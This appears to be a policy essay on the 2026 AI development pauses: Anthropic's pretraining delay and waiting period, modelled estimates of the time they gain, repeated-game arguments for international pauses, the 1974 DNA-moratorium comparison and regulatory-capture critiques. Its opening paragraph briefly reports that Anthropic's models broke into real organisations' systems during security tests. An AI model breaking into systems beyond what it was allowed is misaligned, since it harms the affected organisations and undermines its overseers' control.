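Anthropic at first argued that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, though the consequences were less serious than at Hugging Face. The disclosure weakened Anthropic's earlier argument. Axios observed at the time that neither company was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

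The pretraining delay became widely known on 30 November through Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said no incident had prompted the decision, but Anthropic needed time to improve the security of the model's parameters, which a thief could copy, and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

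Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and it is now moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The delay left the current models available to customers, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

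Anthropic also kept releasing new models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. The pretraining delay could not have held these models back, because Anthropic had already trained them. A halt on pretraining affects customers only when the next generation would have been ready, and by then it will be hard to tell how much of the wait the halt caused.

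Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best evidence of a delay is the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that argument but points out that the company still sets the dates and judges when security is good enough.

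The 14-day wait is no easier to check. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei named nobody who would check this or record which jobs used the new model.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators have since started work, and Anthropic could answer most of the objection with little effort by asking them to confirm the dates and publish what they find.

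### How much time the delays gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group that proposed selling all computation to customers. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect.

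The estimate is so low because most other research continues during a halt on pretraining, and the delayed run can use what Anthropic's researchers learned in the meantime.

A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies repeatedly. The table gives median estimates of the delay to three milestones. The estimates for the first two come from Lifland, and those for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

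| Length of wait | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results are not independent confirmation. They explain that the gain is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

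Simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times as fast as the one before, and the company must wait *w* days before using it. During the wait, researchers using the old model complete work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new one. The time lost is

*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*)

If each model speeds up research by a quarter, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days, and ten such waits in a row would delay it by 120 days. If each model doubles the speed of research, each 60-day wait delays it by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows development most when AI is speeding up research most, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod".

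Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a developer that improved its models in many small steps might seldom trigger it. The figures are medians from wide distributions, and they come from a model of AI research whose main quantities nobody has measured well, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

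Amodei argued in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. They conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time, whether or not a year or two would be enough.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, by his account, only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But if Lifland is right that the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, Anthropic probably loses little of its lead. Safety researchers would also gain little extra time before the next dangerous capability.

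The days gained do not measure everything the company did, however. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that moving many researchers from capability work to safety is also a significant sacrifice. Better protection for a model's parameters is useful however soon the next model arrives, because anyone who stole them could skip the training run.

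### The disagreement about pausing first

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues in the November essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is compatible with calling a pause "infeasible" only if he means a pause by the whole industry or the world, since he evidently thinks that one company can stop.

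He proposes instead that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with China while keeping their controls on chip exports. Some agreements between companies need government support because they are legally difficult, presumably under competition law. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers the objection that China would catch up by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

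Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Pausing first would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China by other means.

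Much of the disagreement concerns how long safety research will take. Amodei appears to think that, with the right choices, a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, although Lifland concedes that Amodei never quite says so. The AI Futures Project thinks that developers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. An American lead of six to 12 months would be too short for that, so China would have to slow down too. If the group is right, Amodei's plan would not be enough to make the risks very small.

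The group's plan has a weakness in the order of its steps. If the United States paused and China did not, each month of talks would use up a month of the American lead, and the talks could easily take more than a year. As China caught up, it would have less reason to settle. The nuclear record gives this worry some support, since the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 while its diplomats were still negotiating a ban. A pause with a published end date, renewable if the talks made progress, would limit the loss but send a weaker signal.

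Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects to another part of Amodei's reasoning, Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy. Under this strategy, the company stays near the front of the field and sets an example of safe practice that other companies have to match. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, but claims that Anthropic's record justifies the approach. Mowshowitz replies that rivals then copy Anthropic's speed along with its safety practices. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the added speed, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

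The pauses of 2026 don't show whether rivals would hold to a joint halt. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to follow. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published an essay proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could become. According to Tech Trenches, it contained no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Neither company made its halts depend on the other. They could act alone because the halts were short compared with the gaps between them, so a company that stopped for several weeks could expect to face much the same competition when it resumed.

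### A pause as a repeated game

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday of Berkeley, who proposed the hardwired pause, are more hopeful. They argue in Mint that governments face a repeated game, in which the same players repeatedly face the same choice and can respond to what the others did last time. A government that cheats gains for a while, but once the others find out, the agreement collapses and everybody races. The loss from that can outweigh the gain from cheating.

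Game theorists have a standard condition for when this threat is enough. Suppose a year of keeping the pause is worth *c* to a country, a year of undetected cheating is worth *d*, and a year of open racing is worth *p*, with *d* the largest and *p* the smallest. The country values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, so a patient government has a *δ* near 1. If the others take *T* years to catch a cheat, the country does best to keep the pause when

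*δ*ᵀ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*)

With invented values of 3 for the pause, 7 for cheating and 1 for racing, the right-hand side is 4/6, or about 0.67. A government then needs a *δ* of at least 0.67 if monitors catch a cheat within a year, and about 0.87 if they take three years. Faster detection therefore lets less patient governments cooperate.

Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge both requirements, warning that policymakers in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience and that cheating could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient, which would increase *T* in the formula. They still think the history of nuclear arms control makes an agreement worth trying.

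The formula assumes that the game continues after somebody cheats. Amodei fears an authoritarian state building powerful AI first partly because the game might then end. If a secret training run gave one country a lasting military advantage, the others could not punish it afterwards, so the threat of a renewed race would not deter cheating. The problem was less severe with nuclear testing, because a government that broke a moratorium gained better warheads but still faced its rivals' existing ones.

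The repeated-game argument is therefore strongest if powerful AI arrives gradually, over several training runs that monitors could detect, and much weaker if one undetected run could be decisive. Few people can claim to know which is true. A country that feared the second case would want inspections in place before it stopped training, whereas the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first.

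### How the comparison with 1974 holds up

Josh Thorsteinson, who has written about running university groups on AI safety, doubts that a voluntary moratorium on AI would work. In an online comment, he listed five differences between such a moratorium and the recombinant DNA pause, which biologists kept as far as anyone could tell. He added that he had not studied other voluntary moratoria in depth.

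The 1970s biologists belonged to a small community, mostly in the United States, whereas AI researchers are numerous and work all over the world. The difference matters less for the largest training runs than for research in general, because only a few companies own enough chips for such runs. It would matter more as training became cheaper.

He also notes that the biologists stopped for only a few months and expected their work to resume, while an effective AI pause would need to last much longer and probably have no fixed end. The events of 2026 support him. OpenAI and Anthropic announced halts of days or weeks, tied to repairs they could complete. Anthropic can extend its delay, but it still named a month for the work to begin.

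His third example, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme during the Western pause, shows that voluntary restraint among Western scientists did not bind a rival government, not that a halt is impossible. The proposed chip inspections are meant to deal with that problem, though nobody has yet tried them between rival powers.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause on training more powerful models, and developers ignored it. Of the items on Thorsteinson's list, this one is the most out of date. Amodei now says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that they can from today's. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI down, according to The AI Daily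 Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Few of them would have signed such a statement three years earlier, but signing one is much easier than stopping work.

His last point is the hardest to answer. The incentives to build transformative AI are far greater than any biologist had in 1974. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A company that stopped for long would have to justify the pause to investors as well as staff, whereas the biologists' main funder was a government agency with no product to sell.

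Investors did not seem to mind a six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI, though part of the rise came from index funds that had to buy the stock by the close of trading that day. A year's delay, with rivals still training, would be a much harder test of investors' tolerance.

### Whether a slowdown favours the leaders

Critics say the companies asking for rules would gain from them. The AI Daily Brief reports that the July statement drew accusations of regulatory capture and of naivety about China. Some critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

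The economic version of the charge is that safety rules burden a challenger more than a large company, because both pay about the same amount to comply. The blog Tech Trenches makes this argument about Amodei's proposed law, which would require government testing, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days. A newly listed company can afford these, the blogger argues, while a firm trying to reach the frontier would pay for them from a much smaller budget.

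According to the legal site Lawfare, Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to exempt smaller companies unlikely to build frontier models. He points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose provisions apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Start-ups dispute that such thresholds free them from the extra work of compliance.

The reply is fairly convincing for small firms. A company that wants to reach the frontier also faces costs far larger than any evaluator's. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. A waiting period might even favour challengers if it applied only to models more capable than any already in use, because it would hold back the leader and leave the followers free to catch up.

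A full halt on training would protect the leading companies much more, which is why the Berkeley authors warned about monopolists. Competition among several companies with similar models would restrain prices somewhat. The voluntary halts of 2026 did not raise this problem because they bound only the companies that announced them.

Anthropic's requests to Congress give critics better grounds for suspicion. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models and for states to be free to go further in most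 areas.

Tech Trenches considers the private draft the better guide to what Anthropic wants. But the company had said within days of the full text's appearance that it would change the language on state law, and Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the November essay, strongly agrees with Amodei's new position on it. The November proposal for a speed limit came with no text and no sponsor, so lawmakers will be able to judge Amodei's sincerity only when a bill exists.
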